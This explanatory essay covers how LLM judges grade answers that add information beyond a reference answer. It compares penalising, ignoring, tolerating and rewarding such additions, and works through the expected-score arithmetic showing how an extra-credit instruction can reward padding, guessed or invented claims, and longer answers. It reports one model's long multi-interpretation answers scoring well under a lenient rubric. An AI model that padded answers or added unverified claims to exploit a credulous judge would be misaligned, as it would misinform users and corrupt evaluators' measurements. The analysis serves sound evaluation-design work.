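# Rewarding correct information beyond the reference answer: how LLM judges can come to favour longer responses, and how to prevent it

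## What does it mean to credit information beyond the reference answer?

Developers and researchers test language models by asking them questions and grading the answers. For factual questions, they usually have a reference answer that somebody has already established as correct. The simplest way to grade is to have a program check whether the model's answer matches the reference exactly, character for character. This works badly with chat models, which tend to answer in sentences. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked nine models 400 trivia questions. Exact match marked only one answer from the chat version of Llama-2 13B as correct, while a human grader passed 56.5 per cent of the same answers.

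A second language model, called a judge, can do the grading instead. A program inserts the question, the reference answer and the answer under test into a template of instructions, sends the text to the judge and reads back a verdict. In one template from Thakur and colleagues, the question is which Australian Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon title, the reference is "Mark Philippoussis", and the judge must output one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The tested model's score is the share of "correct" verdicts. Other judges return a number. OpenAI offers developers a grader of this kind, which changes any number outside a permitted range to the nearest limit and records 0 if the judge's reply is not a number.

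In a set-up like this, the judge has no search engine or source documents, so it must rely on what it learned in training to assess any claim in an answer that is missing from the reference.

Suppose the question is "What number do I call in an emergency in France?", the reference answer is "112", and a model's response is "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." The second sentence is true but isn't in the reference answer. Whoever writes the judge's instructions has to decide how that sentence should affect the score.

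### Scoring one answer and comparing two

Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* divides its ready-made judge prompts into pointwise and pairwise. A pointwise judge scores one answer, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. A model's win rate is the share of these pairwise comparisons that its answers win. Either kind of judge may also receive a reference answer, though pairwise judging is more common for open-ended tasks where no reference exists.

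Suppose a pairwise judge has to choose between "112" and "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." The answers differ only in the added sentence, so unless the prompt allows a tie, the verdict depends on how the judge treats extra information, even if whoever wrote the prompt never thought about it.

By contrast, a pointwise judge that grades only right or wrong can't reward additions, because the bare "112" already gets full marks. An evaluator who wants to reward them needs a scale with room above "matches the reference", such as 4 out of 5 for a match and 5 for a match with a worthwhile addition.

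### Four policies towards extra information

An evaluator can penalise extra information, ignore it, tolerate it or reward it. Published graders do all of these, often without naming the choice.

Exact match is the bluntest way to penalise added information, since any extra word fails the answer. A subtler way is to measure recall and precision. Recall is the share of the desired content that an answer covers. Precision is the share of the answer's content that is good, so unwanted additions lower it. Depending on the metric, "good" may mean true, needed, or both.

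RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, has a metric called factual correctness. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) write in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* that a language model splits the answer and the reference into single claims, compares the two sets, and computes precision, recall and F1, an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that the calculation counts true positives, false positives and false negatives. The metric uses agreement with the reference as a proxy for quality, so it probably counts a true claim that the reference lacks as a false positive.

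The cost is easy to work out. The reference "112" holds one claim. An answer that states it and adds *k* other claims has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/(*k* + 1), which gives

F1 = 2 / (*k* + 2).

The ambulance sentence lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, and five equally useful additions would lower it to 0.29. Gharsallah and colleagues found that this metric tracked deliberate errors better than judges that scored the whole answer at once. But they made those errors only by altering facts already in the answer, so the result is not evidence that the metric scores additions sensibly.

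Some judges penalise extra content without using a reference answer. The documentation for *OpenEvals* (2025), a package of ready-made judges, opens with a conciseness judge. Asked about the weather in San Francisco, a model replies, "Thanks for asking! The current weather in San Francisco is sunny and 90 degrees." The judge fails this reply, citing the greeting and extra content.

Ignoring extra information means looking for the reference and disregarding everything else. Inspect, the evaluation framework of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), has a scorer that only checks whether the target string appears anywhere in the output. Databricks' *Correctness judge* does something similar for meaning, checking only that a response contains the facts the evaluator listed. Even simple string matching can be useful. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, it ranked the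 nine models almost exactly as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.99), although its scores were too low. However, the chat models in that study were told to answer in a few words, so they had little opportunity to pass by listing every possible answer.

Graders of short factual questions usually allow extra information in an answer, a practice older than language models. Under NIST's *Assessor Instructions* for TREC-8, a 1999 question-answering competition, human assessors were to accept an answer that came with "miscellaneous other stuff", but "probably judge no" if the other text interfered with recognising the answer. Later graders instead reject extra information when it contradicts the answer. *context_template*, from the software library LangChain, allows an answer to go beyond the true one if it contains no "conflicting statements", although this version of the template supplies a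 background passage and no separate true answer. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) includes the instruction: "Extra details are allowed if they do not change or contradict the answer."

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates the policy with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that also gives the minutes of the goals is graded correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect, as is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. OpenAI admitted only questions with a single, indisputable answer, so a grader can usually tell an added detail from a competing answer.

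These wordings can lead to different grades when a response adds a false claim unrelated to the reference. Suppose the response is "112. The call costs two euros", when calls to 112 are free. The false claim does not contradict "112", so the response counts as correct on a literal reading of SimpleQA's definition and of Handa and Azad's prompt. It would fail under the guidelines that Thakur and colleagues gave their human graders, which allow extra information only if it is neither incorrect nor at odds with the rest of the answer. A judge using LangChain's template could pass or fail it, because the judge must also grade on factual accuracy.

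The remaining policy is to reward correct additions, which none of the graders above does. An extra-credit instruction is a line in the prompt that directs the judge to raise the score when an answer adds correct information beyond the reference. A published instruction for G-Eval, a method of scoring against written criteria, gives extra credit to answers with more depth. Some prompts have the judge record additions in a separate field from the correctness grade.

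### The superset category and what it is worth

One widely copied prompt, from OpenAI's open-source test collection Evals, has an explicit category for answers with extra information. The judge compares the facts in a submission with those in an expert answer and picks one of five letters. Letter B is for a submission that is a superset of the expert answer and "fully consistent with it".

The prompt only sorts answers into categories. Whoever uses it assigns a score to each category, and so decides how much credit extra information gets. In Promptfoo's *Factuality*, the documentation of a check in a testing tool, every category passes except disagreement. *Challenge 6.3*, a lesson in a free online course, uses the same five letters with a graded scale.

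| Letter | Relation of the answer to the reference | Promptfoo default | *Challenge 6.3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Consistent subset | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | Consistent superset | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | All the same details | 1 | 1 |
| D | Disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| E | Differences that do not matter for factuality | 1 | 1 |

Promptfoo tolerates additions by default and, more surprisingly, omissions too. The lesson deducts 0.4 points for a superset, even though it describes one as "correct and more detailed". Promptfoo's values are adjustable, so a user who lowered C to 0.8 and left B at 1 would create an extra-credit scheme without changing the prompt.

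Braintrust's *Autoevals*, a library that adapts many of its graders from the same OpenAI project, also has a Factuality grader. Its documentation gives the score's range, 0 to 1, but not the value for a superset. The lesson's 0.6 isn't evidence of the value Autoevals uses, so anyone reading an Autoevals score should first look up that value in the template file.

The categories also overlap. An answer that contains everything in the reference and more is a superset, but it also "contains all the same details", which is the definition of C. It might qualify for E as well, if the judge thinks the extra information is harmless. Promptfoo illustrates E with a rounding difference, 384,000 km to the Moon against 384,400 km, but the wording doesn't limit E to such cases. The judge's choice among these letters makes no difference under Promptfoo's defaults, but on the lesson's scale it determines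 whether the same answer gets 0.6 or 1.

*Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) defines the relation more sharply using entailment, where one text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The answer "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly" entails the reference "112", but not the reverse, so the answer covers the reference and adds detail. If only the reference entails the answer, the answer has left something out. The paper reports that grades based on entailment agree well with human grades on two standard sets of questions.

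Neither definition requires the extra information to be true. "112. The call costs two euros" entails "112" just as well as the ambulance answer does, and it is just as consistent with the reference. A judge that follows the five-way prompt exactly can label both answers B.

### What an answer can add

"Extra information" can mean several different things. Every answer in the table below contains the reference answer. The figure for Lyon is deliberately invented. An ideal judge here is one that judges truth and relevance well but doesn't know everything.

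| What the answer adds | Answer to "What number do I call in an emergency in France?" | Would an ideal judge credit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." | Yes |
| Repetition | "112. In France, the number to call in an emergency is 112." | No |
| True but irrelevant fact | "112. France borders Spain." | No |
| Unverifiable addition | "112. Operators in Lyon answer within six seconds on average." | No, unless it can check the claim |
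| False claim | "112. The call costs two euros." | No, and it would take marks off |
| Several rival answers | "112, 911 or 999." | No, and it would mark the answer wrong |

Enrichment is added content that is true, relevant, new within the answer and useful to the person who asked. Repetition and irrelevant facts are both padding. Usefulness is the hardest condition to judge because it depends on the asker's situation, which the judge may not be able to tell from the question. For example, someone who asks for an emergency number while planning a holiday may be glad to get the ambulance number as well, but someone who asks the same question during an emergency needs one number, and a second gives them more to think about.

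Precision depends on what counts as good. The irrelevant fact "France borders Spain" is true, so an answer containing it has perfect precision if good means true, but a precision of one half if good means needed. A metric that measures only truth therefore cannot detect this kind of padding. The ambulance sentence is both true and needed, so it lowers precision only if good means "found in the reference".

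The hardest additions to score are claims that the judge can neither confirm nor refute. Such claims may well be correct, and a model with more knowledge than its judge will make them regularly. Deducting marks would penalise the model for that knowledge, but giving credit would reward fabrication, since confident, specific claims are easy to invent. Giving no credit and deducting nothing seems the least bad rule, although some correct and useful additions will then go unrewarded.

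Rival answers to the same question should be distinguished from several answers that each serve a different need. "112 for any emergency, 15 for an ambulance, 17 for the police, 18 for the fire brigade" gives the purpose of each number, whereas "112, 911 or 999" leaves the asker to guess. Handa and Azad's prompt draws this distinction fairly well. It rejects responses that give several possible answers "for the same target" without choosing one, but permits information about other named entities. Judges can apply a rule of this sort. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B each rejected about 90 per cent of answers with too many entities, such as a list of the five Tudor monarchs that also included James I. Such answers were rare in the sample, and both judges are much weaker than current models.

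The four policies differ in which of the six answers they can tell apart. A check for the string "112" passes all six. Claim-matching F1 gives 0.67 to the enriched answer and also to the irrelevant, unverifiable and false ones, because each adds one unmatched claim. It gives the rival answers 0.5 if it counts each number as a claim. A tolerant grader of the SimpleQA type fails the rival answers and gives everything else full marks, quite possibly including the answer with the two-euro call. Only a policy that rewards additions can score the ambulance answer above a bare "112". To do that properly, the judge has to work out which row of the table each added sentence belongs in, and the reference answer doesn't help because it contains only "112". If the judge counts any plausible and consistent sentence as enrichment, the sentences about the Spanish border and the operators in Lyon earn the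 bonus too.

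## Why not simply ignore or penalise extra information?

A reference is often a worse answer than the one being tested. Its writer may have kept it short, drawn on a single source, or written it years ago. A judge that ignores or penalises whatever such a reference lacks doesn't have to sort good additions from bad, but it will underrate the models that give the most correct information.

One complaint is that judges fail good answers because of their extra content. The other is that judges pass these answers but score them no higher than answers that only match the reference. Ignoring extra content addresses only the first complaint, which is the one most of the evidence concerns.

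### When the reference is too narrow or wrong

Sometimes the reference just lacks a synonym. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests what models know about early-grade literacy. During its development, many models kept offering the same unlisted synonym, which showed the developers that some of their lists of accepted answers were missing valid ones.

Judges tend to follow even a bad reference because the standard protocol, described in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), is to grade against whatever reference they receive. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested some judges with a deliberately wrong solution to each question. Those judges gave some correct student answers scores close to zero.

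Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when the task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in summaries of news articles. It wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the correct sentences when it could see only the article, and 70 per cent when it could also see a correct summary written by a person. They explain that two good summaries pick different facts, so a faithful sentence looks unsupported if the reference leaves it out. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

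The most direct report of judges penalising extra detail is *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean fire-safety law. It used 876 questions that people had put to the National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as references. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to output 1 if an answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise. The prompt didn't mention extra detail. Two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand, and the judge agreed with the human grade 88.3 per cent of the time.

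When the judge and the humans disagreed, the judge was almost always stricter. It failed an answer that the humans passed in 10.8 per cent of cases, and passed one that they failed in only 0.9 per cent. Since the humans passed 72 per cent of the answers, the judge rejected about one in seven of the answers they passed.

Chae and colleagues don't report how many of those rejections were due to extra detail. They write that the rejections occurred "predominantly" where the official reply was concise, because the judge tended to penalise answers more specific than the reference. But elsewhere they illustrate the judge's strictness with answers that are consistent with the reference but underspecified. So 10.8 per cent is an upper limit on the share of answers that the judge wrongly failed for saying too much.

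Their worked example is also ambiguous. The question was whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without a fire detector. The official reply was that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places open to outside air, and that the local fire station could advise on the details. The model listed all eight exemptions in the standard, including bathrooms and press factories. The judge failed this answer and the human passed it. Chae and colleagues think the judge probably failed it for leaving out the advice to consult the fire station, but the judge output only a digit, so this is a guess. Most of the list has nothing to do with ramps, and a strict human examiner might also have failed the answer.

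References also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular question sets and checked their reference answers against the web. Between 24 and 64 per cent of these reference answers were out of date by July 2025. One set still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong.

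Models lost marks in this way unevenly, which can change their ranking, and the ranking is often all an evaluator wants. On the time-sensitive part of one dataset, Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that was marked wrong against the outdated reference 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. These figures are approximate because the search system that Jiang and colleagues used to find current answers was right only about nine times in ten.

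However, stale references are a weaker argument for extra credit than they seem. The answer "India" contradicts the outdated reference "China" instead of adding to it, so a bonus for correct additions wouldn't help. The reference needs updating. A bonus helps only when the old answer is still part of the new one, as with a list of prizewinners that has grown since the reference was written.

### Grading only the listed claims

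If judges fail good answers for saying too much, the obvious fix is to tell them to ignore the excess. *LF-VIDEOQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) does this for 6,327 questions about what film characters know and believe. Each question has a rubric with an average of 2.4 "core" claims and 1.4 "context" claims. A complete answer must state the core claims. It may leave out the context claims but must not contradict them.

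One question is about how the musician Delta Slim reacts to a job offer from Stack in the film *Sinners*. The core claims are that Slim first refuses because he is committed to playing elsewhere, and that a higher offer then persuades him. One of the context claims is that he believes the promised pay and beer are genuine.

The judge labels every listed claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted. Its prompt states that extra content "is not graded here and must not influence any verdict". The scores are

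recall = core claims asserted / core claims listed

precision = listed claims asserted / (listed claims asserted + listed claims contradicted).

If the judge ignores extra information, a model can't lose marks for a correct addition, and padding and unverifiable additions earn nothing in themselves. The judge only compares an answer with a list, so it needs no knowledge of the film and its judgements are fairly repeatable. When Shaar and colleagues had three models judge the same 27,875 claims, agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance, was 0.71 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

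The method is also cheap. Model fees for writing and verifying the questions, answers and rubrics came to about $1,200, excluding the computing time to process the screenplays. The rubrics are imperfect, though. Two human annotators checked 494 of the claims, and both found 80.4 per cent of them factually supported.

The method misses false claims about anything the list does not cover. Suppose an answer makes every listed claim about Delta Slim and then adds ten invented ones, such as that he asked Stack for a train ticket to Memphis and that the two men were cousins. Its recall and precision are both 1, because none of the inventions contradicts a listed claim. Precision here is the share of *listed* claims that the answer gets right, out of those it takes a position on, so a precision of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of what a model wrote was true.

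Useful additions also go unrewarded. When the lists are made, a verifying model checks each draft claim against the screenplay and rejects it when unsure, on the reasoning that a wrong claim corrupts every grade while a missing one does little harm. That is sensible when only listed claims count, but it inevitably leaves some true and relevant claims off the list, and a model that includes them in its answer gets no credit for them.

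### Widening the reference in advance

The alternative is to add worthwhile extra information to the rubric before grading starts. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) built GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question's rubric is meant to cover everything a complete answer might contain.

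The rubric starts as a structured outline. Each entry is a single fact, a list in which every item is required, a list from which any sufficient selection is accepted, an ordered process, or a relationship between things. Each entry is also labelled by importance as Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context. These tiers resemble the older practice of sorting the facts on an assessor's list, called nuggets, into vital and okay. Fixed rules then turn the outline into separate checks, 15 per question on average, because judges are more consistent on narrow checks than on a complicated whole.

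When any selection from a list is acceptable, the rules use thresholds. For example, the outline for a question about which dishes use a certain ingredient might list seven acceptable dishes. The rules then produce one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. Naming two dishes meets the basic requirement, and each further dish earns more credit. For lists of more than seven items, the rules replace the individual checks with a few higher thresholds so that one long list doesn't dominate the rubric.

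For each check the judge decides whether the answer meets it (1 point), partially meets it (0.5), misses it (0) or contradicts it (−2). If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of each verdict within a tier, the tier's score is

*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

Meeting five checks and missing one gives 0.83, while meeting five and contradicting one gives 0.43, so a model does better to leave a point out than to guess wrongly. The final score weights the three tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a tier is empty, the others share its weight.

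If the seven dishes were the whole rubric and the unused weight were divided proportionally between the two tiers in use, an answer with two listed dishes would score 0.76 and an answer with all seven would score 1. This gives a bonus for going beyond the minimum, but only for items that people have checked.

The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 per cent. It missed 29 per cent of the checks and contradicted 4 per cent, and omissions far outnumbered contradictions for every other model too. A grader that only looked for errors would have overlooked most of the difference between these models, which is good evidence that completeness deserves its own score. A false claim counts only if it contradicts something on the list, so these results don't show that the answers were nearly free of false claims. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, all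 14 models stayed in the same order, with scores within two points.

The main drawback is the labour needed to write the rubrics. For each question, a language model researches the subject on the web, drafts a rubric with citations, audits the draft and searches again. Human annotators revise the result, the model refines it further, and the annotators review it again. Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the model's drafts, so they used a small in-house team whose members had to pass a quiz and attend two training sessions. They dropped 30 questions because they couldn't produce sound rubrics for them.

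The list still doesn't cover every good dish. A dish outside the seven "neither helps nor hurts", so an answer that names two good dishes that aren't on the list fails the Answer-Critical check if the judge applies it literally. This is the narrow-reference problem again, though it should come up much less often.

### When a bonus is still needed

The emergency-number question from the previous section shows where the approaches differ. In the table below, the short list contains only "112". The wider list adds the direct numbers for an ambulance, the police and the fire brigade, but its author forgot 114, the French emergency number for people who can't hear or speak.

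| Sentence added to "112" | Short list only | Wider list | Open-ended bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." | No effect | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| "If you can't speak, you can text 114." | No effect | No effect | Raises the score if the judge knows it is true |
| "Operators in Lyon answer within six seconds on average." | No effect | No effect | Raises the score if the judge believes it |
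| "The call costs two euros." | No effect | No effect | Raises the score if the judge believes it |

Only the open-ended bonus can credit the sentence about 114, but it is also the only option that can reward the two invented claims below it. Whether to accept that risk depends mostly on how much correct information a list can capture. If a question has one answer or a small set of answers, an evaluator can list them and ignore everything else. For open-ended questions that will be used to test many models, a wider list is probably worth the work. The list can also be improved over time. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, for example, could extend its list after models repeatedly gave a synonym that wasn't on it. A person has to check such additions first, because models can just as easily repeat the same mistake.

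For the remaining questions, nobody can prepare a good list. Some come from a real user, are asked only once, and need a grade the same day. Others are so open or so specialised that the models under test can give correct information the rubric writers don't know. If the evaluator also needs to score a better answer above an adequate one, rather than just pass both, the judge must have discretion to reward unlisted content. None of the lists is enough to catch false additions, so the evaluator needs a separate check on everything the answer asserts.

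## Why can this instruction reward longer answers?

An open-ended bonus rewards added claims that the judge accepts, so longer answers have an advantage because they have room for more claims. They have this advantage even when the judge has no separate bias toward length. Its size depends on how often the added claims are true, how often the judge detects the false ones, and how many points each outcome is worth.

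### The expected gain from one more claim

The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a language model has already given the reference answer and could add one more claim, which is true with probability *p*. The judge accepts every true claim and accepts a false one with probability *f*. An accepted claim adds *b* points to the score, and a rejected claim subtracts *c* points.

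The judge accepts the claim if it is true, or if it is false and the judge misses the error. The probability of one or the other is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The judge rejects the claim only if it is false and the judge notices, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The expected gain from adding the claim is therefore

*b*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*] − *c*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

Suppose *b* and *c* are both 1 and the claim is 60 per cent likely to be true. The table shows, for three judges, the expected gain from adding the claim and the probability of truth above which that gain is positive.

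| Chance that the judge accepts a false claim (*f*) | Expected gain when *p* = 0.6 | Adding a claim pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0 (any claim pays) |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The most credulous of these judges accepts a false claim 70 per cent of the time and rejects it 30 per cent of the time, so even a claim that is certainly false gains 0.4 points on average.

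A better judge reduces the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it. The judge in the last row never accepts a false claim, yet it still rewards any guess that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If a model adds ten claims that are each 60 per cent likely to be true, on average six are true and four are false. The score rises by two points, and the user has to read four false statements.

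This happens because *b* = *c* lets one true claim make up for one false one. An evaluator who thinks a false claim does more harm than a true one does good can raise the penalty. With *c* = 4 and *b* = 1, the perfect fact-checker gives a claim a positive expected score only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be true, and the claim at 60 per cent loses a point on average. But the penalty applies only to errors the judge catches. The judge with *f* = 0.7 would still give that claim an expected gain of 0.4, and the penalty would have to be more than 7.3 times the bonus for the claim to lose points on average. Experiments are needed to measure how often real judges miss false claims.

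Many instructions reward correct additions but don't mention a penalty for wrong ones. If the judge takes that literally, *c* is 0, and an extra claim can raise the score but never lower it.

### True claims that nobody needs

The formula does not include relevance. "France borders Spain" is almost certain to be true, so adding it to "112" gains nearly the full point from all three judges. A useful claim that is only 60 per cent likely to be true gains 0.2 from the perfect fact-checker. A bonus for truth alone is therefore largest for the safest statements, which are often ones the reader already knows or has no use for.

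The obvious fix is to credit only additions that are both correct and relevant, but this can still reward longer answers. The judge must now also assess relevance, and its error rate is probably high because relevance depends on the asker's situation. Suppose the judge gives a point for a true but irrelevant claim with probability *r* and deducts a point otherwise. The expected gain from adding the claim is *r* − (1 − *r*), which is positive whenever *r* is above one half. If the judge instead ignores the irrelevant claims it recognises, adding them never lowers the score, and raises it whenever the judge mistakes one for relevant.

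### What happens without a cap

If the judge credits each claim separately and without limit, the gains add up. With *f* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6, five extra claims raise the expected score by 1.4 points and twenty raise it by 5.6. To maximise its score, a model would start with the claims it was surest of and continue until its confidence fell to the break-even point in the table, although with the credulous judge there would be no such stopping point.

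Real judges don't usually work like this. Most give one overall score, so the tenth addition probably counts for less than the first. They also reject some true claims, which lowers the gain. Any score with a maximum limits the gain too, because an answer with full marks can't score higher. An evaluator can also cap the credit for additions directly.

A pairwise judge has no such ceiling. If it prefers the answer with more correct information, an answer with six accepted additions beats one with five, and one with seven beats one with six.

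If two models have the same knowledge, the one that habitually writes longer answers can score higher because it includes more claims that could earn the bonus. This can happen even if the model has no information about the bonus and isn't trying to exploit it.

### A judge that rewards depth

An experiment with ambiguous questions had a problem of this kind. Its questions came from *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,000 questions whose correct answer depends on what the asker means. One question is when the United States left the gold standard. The answer could be 1933, when the government suspended domestic convertibility, 1968, when it dropped the requirement to hold gold reserves behind the currency, or 1971, when President Nixon ended international convertibility. The dataset has a separate reference answer for each interpretation.

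*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset to study when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. A language model played a user who had one interpretation in mind. The assistant could answer immediately or first ask the user up to ten questions. A judge then compared its final answer with the reference for the user's interpretation. An assistant that finds out what the user means should score better than one that guesses.

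The judge was GPT-4o-mini, running G-Eval. Confident AI, a company that promotes the method, describes three stages: a language model turns a plain-language criterion into evaluation steps, a judge applies them to the answer, and the program calculates a score. Developers can also write the steps themselves, as the researchers did here.

In this experiment the judge rated each answer with a whole number from 0 to 10. The program didn't simply take the number that the judge wrote. It averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each, and divided by 10:

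score = (1/10) × Σ *s* × P(*s*), for *s* from 0 to 10.

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the score is 0.68. Extra detail can therefore raise the score by shifting a little probability from 6 to 8, even if 6 remains the most likely number.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took most of their judge's instructions from the original dataset paper, but they made two changes.

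| What the judge considers | Original instructions (2025) | Revised instructions (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Check for facts that contradict the expected answer | The same |
| Omissions | Heavily penalise leaving out critical details | Heavily penalise leaving out what the question asks for |
| Relevance | The answer should address the question directly, without irrelevant information | The same |
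| Extra depth | No instruction | Reward an answer with more depth than the expected one, if it is correct and relevant |

The original judge therefore had no extra-credit instruction. The judge in an earlier version of the dataset paper by Li and colleagues, which had only 200 questions, didn't have one either.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sensibly included what they call an "acumen reward" to stop the judge from marking down answers that were better than the reference. Li and colleagues had mainly tested models that could read passages from Wikipedia, the source of the reference answers. The assistants in the new experiment answered from memory, so they might well give correct details that the reference lacked.

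The prompt doesn't specify how much credit to give for extra depth, so the value of *b* in the calculation above depends on how GPT-4o-mini interprets the word "reward". The OECD's catalogue entry on G-Eval warns of "arbitrariness and bias" from its reliance on language models, and leaving the size of the bonus unspecified allows both.

The scale also has almost no room for a bonus at the top. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues submitted the reference answers word for word, the answers scored 0.995 out of 1, so one that adds useful information to the whole reference can't score noticeably higher. The bonus can therefore only make up for marks lost elsewhere, such as for leaving out a detail.

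Most answers had lost many points. Direct answers, given without a clarifying question, scored about 0.50 to 0.56. Even when models saw the reference and only had to reword it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.63. The prompt for those runs asked for a concise answer, so missing details probably explain part of the loss. If so, the judge was already penalizing brevity before any reward for depth applied. The sample correctness judge in the documentation of DeepEval, the software both research teams used, similarly penalizes brevity. Its instructions say to "heavily penalize omission of detail" and include no matching penalty for excess.

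### Answers that cover every interpretation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They were surprised to find that when the model used more than minimal reasoning, answering directly scored higher than all the interactive methods they tried, in which it first asked what the user meant.

They read some of the answers and found that Flash-Lite wrote much more than other models and covered several possible meanings at once. They call these "shotgun-style" answers. One question was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The film has been remade several times, and three models, all on a low reasoning setting, handled this differently.

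| Model | Approximate length | Versions covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 words | 1947 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 words | 1947, 1994 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75 words | 1947, 1955, 1959, 1973, 1994 |

Flash-Lite's answer says which actor goes with which version, unlike a list of rival answers such as "112, 911 or 999". Of the three answers, only Flash-Lite's would give the right name to a user who meant the 1973 television film. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that such answers suit situations such as web search, where people expect to sift through information. Claude's answer seems a good compromise for this question. Mentioning the second film takes ten words, which is less trouble for the user than answering a clarifying question.

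Flash-Lite's longer list also wrongly gives Macdonald Carey as Santa in the 1959 broadcast. Ed Wynn played Santa in that version, and Carey played the lawyer in the 1955 one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't comment on the error or give the judge's score for this answer. Like the claim that a call to 112 costs two euros, the error wouldn't contradict the expected answer if that answer was about the 1947 film. To catch it, the judge would need information about the cast of a minor television production.

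Covering more versions can raise an answer's score even if the judge doesn't reward depth. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 70 per cent of people who ask about Santa mean the 1947 film, 20 per cent mean the 1994 remake and 10 per cent mean the 1973 one. An answer scores 1 if it includes the version the user meant and 0 otherwise. Naming only the 1947 actor scores 0.7 on average, while naming all three always scores 1. If the judge deducted *d* points for each version the user didn't mean, the full list would score 1 − 2*d* and the single name would average 0.7 − 0.3*d*, because 30 per cent of users meant another version. The list would still score higher on average unless *d* was more than about 0.18.

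In the experiment, *d* appears to have been close to zero. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that their rubric doesn't mark answers down for length, or for covering meanings the user didn't intend, as long as they stay on topic and include the intended one. They conclude that this benefited Flash-Lite's approach.

The instructions tell the judge to check for irrelevant information, but it can still reward longer answers, probably because it is told to check relevance to the question and not to what the user had in mind. Every version of *Miracle on 34th Street* is relevant to the question as the user typed it, although only one may be relevant to the user. The reward for depth is in the same step as the relevance check and uses the same test of relevance. A judge that regards the other versions as on topic has no reason to penalise them, and may count them as depth.

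Li and colleagues partly protected against this in their original study, where the task was to list the different interpretations and answer each one. They combined the judge's scores with a citation score, and deducted points from the total if a model gave too many or too few answers. One model, GLM4-plus, gave about one answer too many per question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed the task to finding the one interpretation the user meant, which makes surplus answers less desirable, but their correctness score does not penalise the number of answers.

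Their other main measure doesn't penalise long answers either. It counts the questions that the assistant asks and the corrections that the user has to make. In the version where the conversation ends after the answer, an assistant that answers at once therefore has an effort of zero, however long its answer is. Their own method for deciding when to ask does penalise long messages. The penalty is zero up to a set number of words, 100 in the main runs, and then increases steadily until it reaches 1 at twice that number. It affects the assistant's decisions but not the judge's score, and the 75-word answer about Santa would have been too short to be penalised anyway.

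### How much of this was due to the reward?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report a run that removed only the reward for depth, so nobody knows whether, or by how much, it raised Flash-Lite's scores. They blame the lack of any penalty for length or unintended meanings. The Santa calculation shows that this lack could be enough to favour longer answers, even without a reward for depth.

A comparison with the original study cannot isolate the effect of the reward either, because the judge's omission rule, the models, the task and the information available to the models also changed.

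The prompts for the interactive methods included an instruction to be complete but to prefer succinct answers, while the prompt for direct answers included only a statement that the model was a helpful assistant. Flash-Lite may have covered more interpretations in its direct answers partly because it had no instruction to be brief. This difference makes the comparison between direct answers and clarifying questions less fair, but it doesn't explain why Flash-Lite's direct answers were longer than other models' direct answers.

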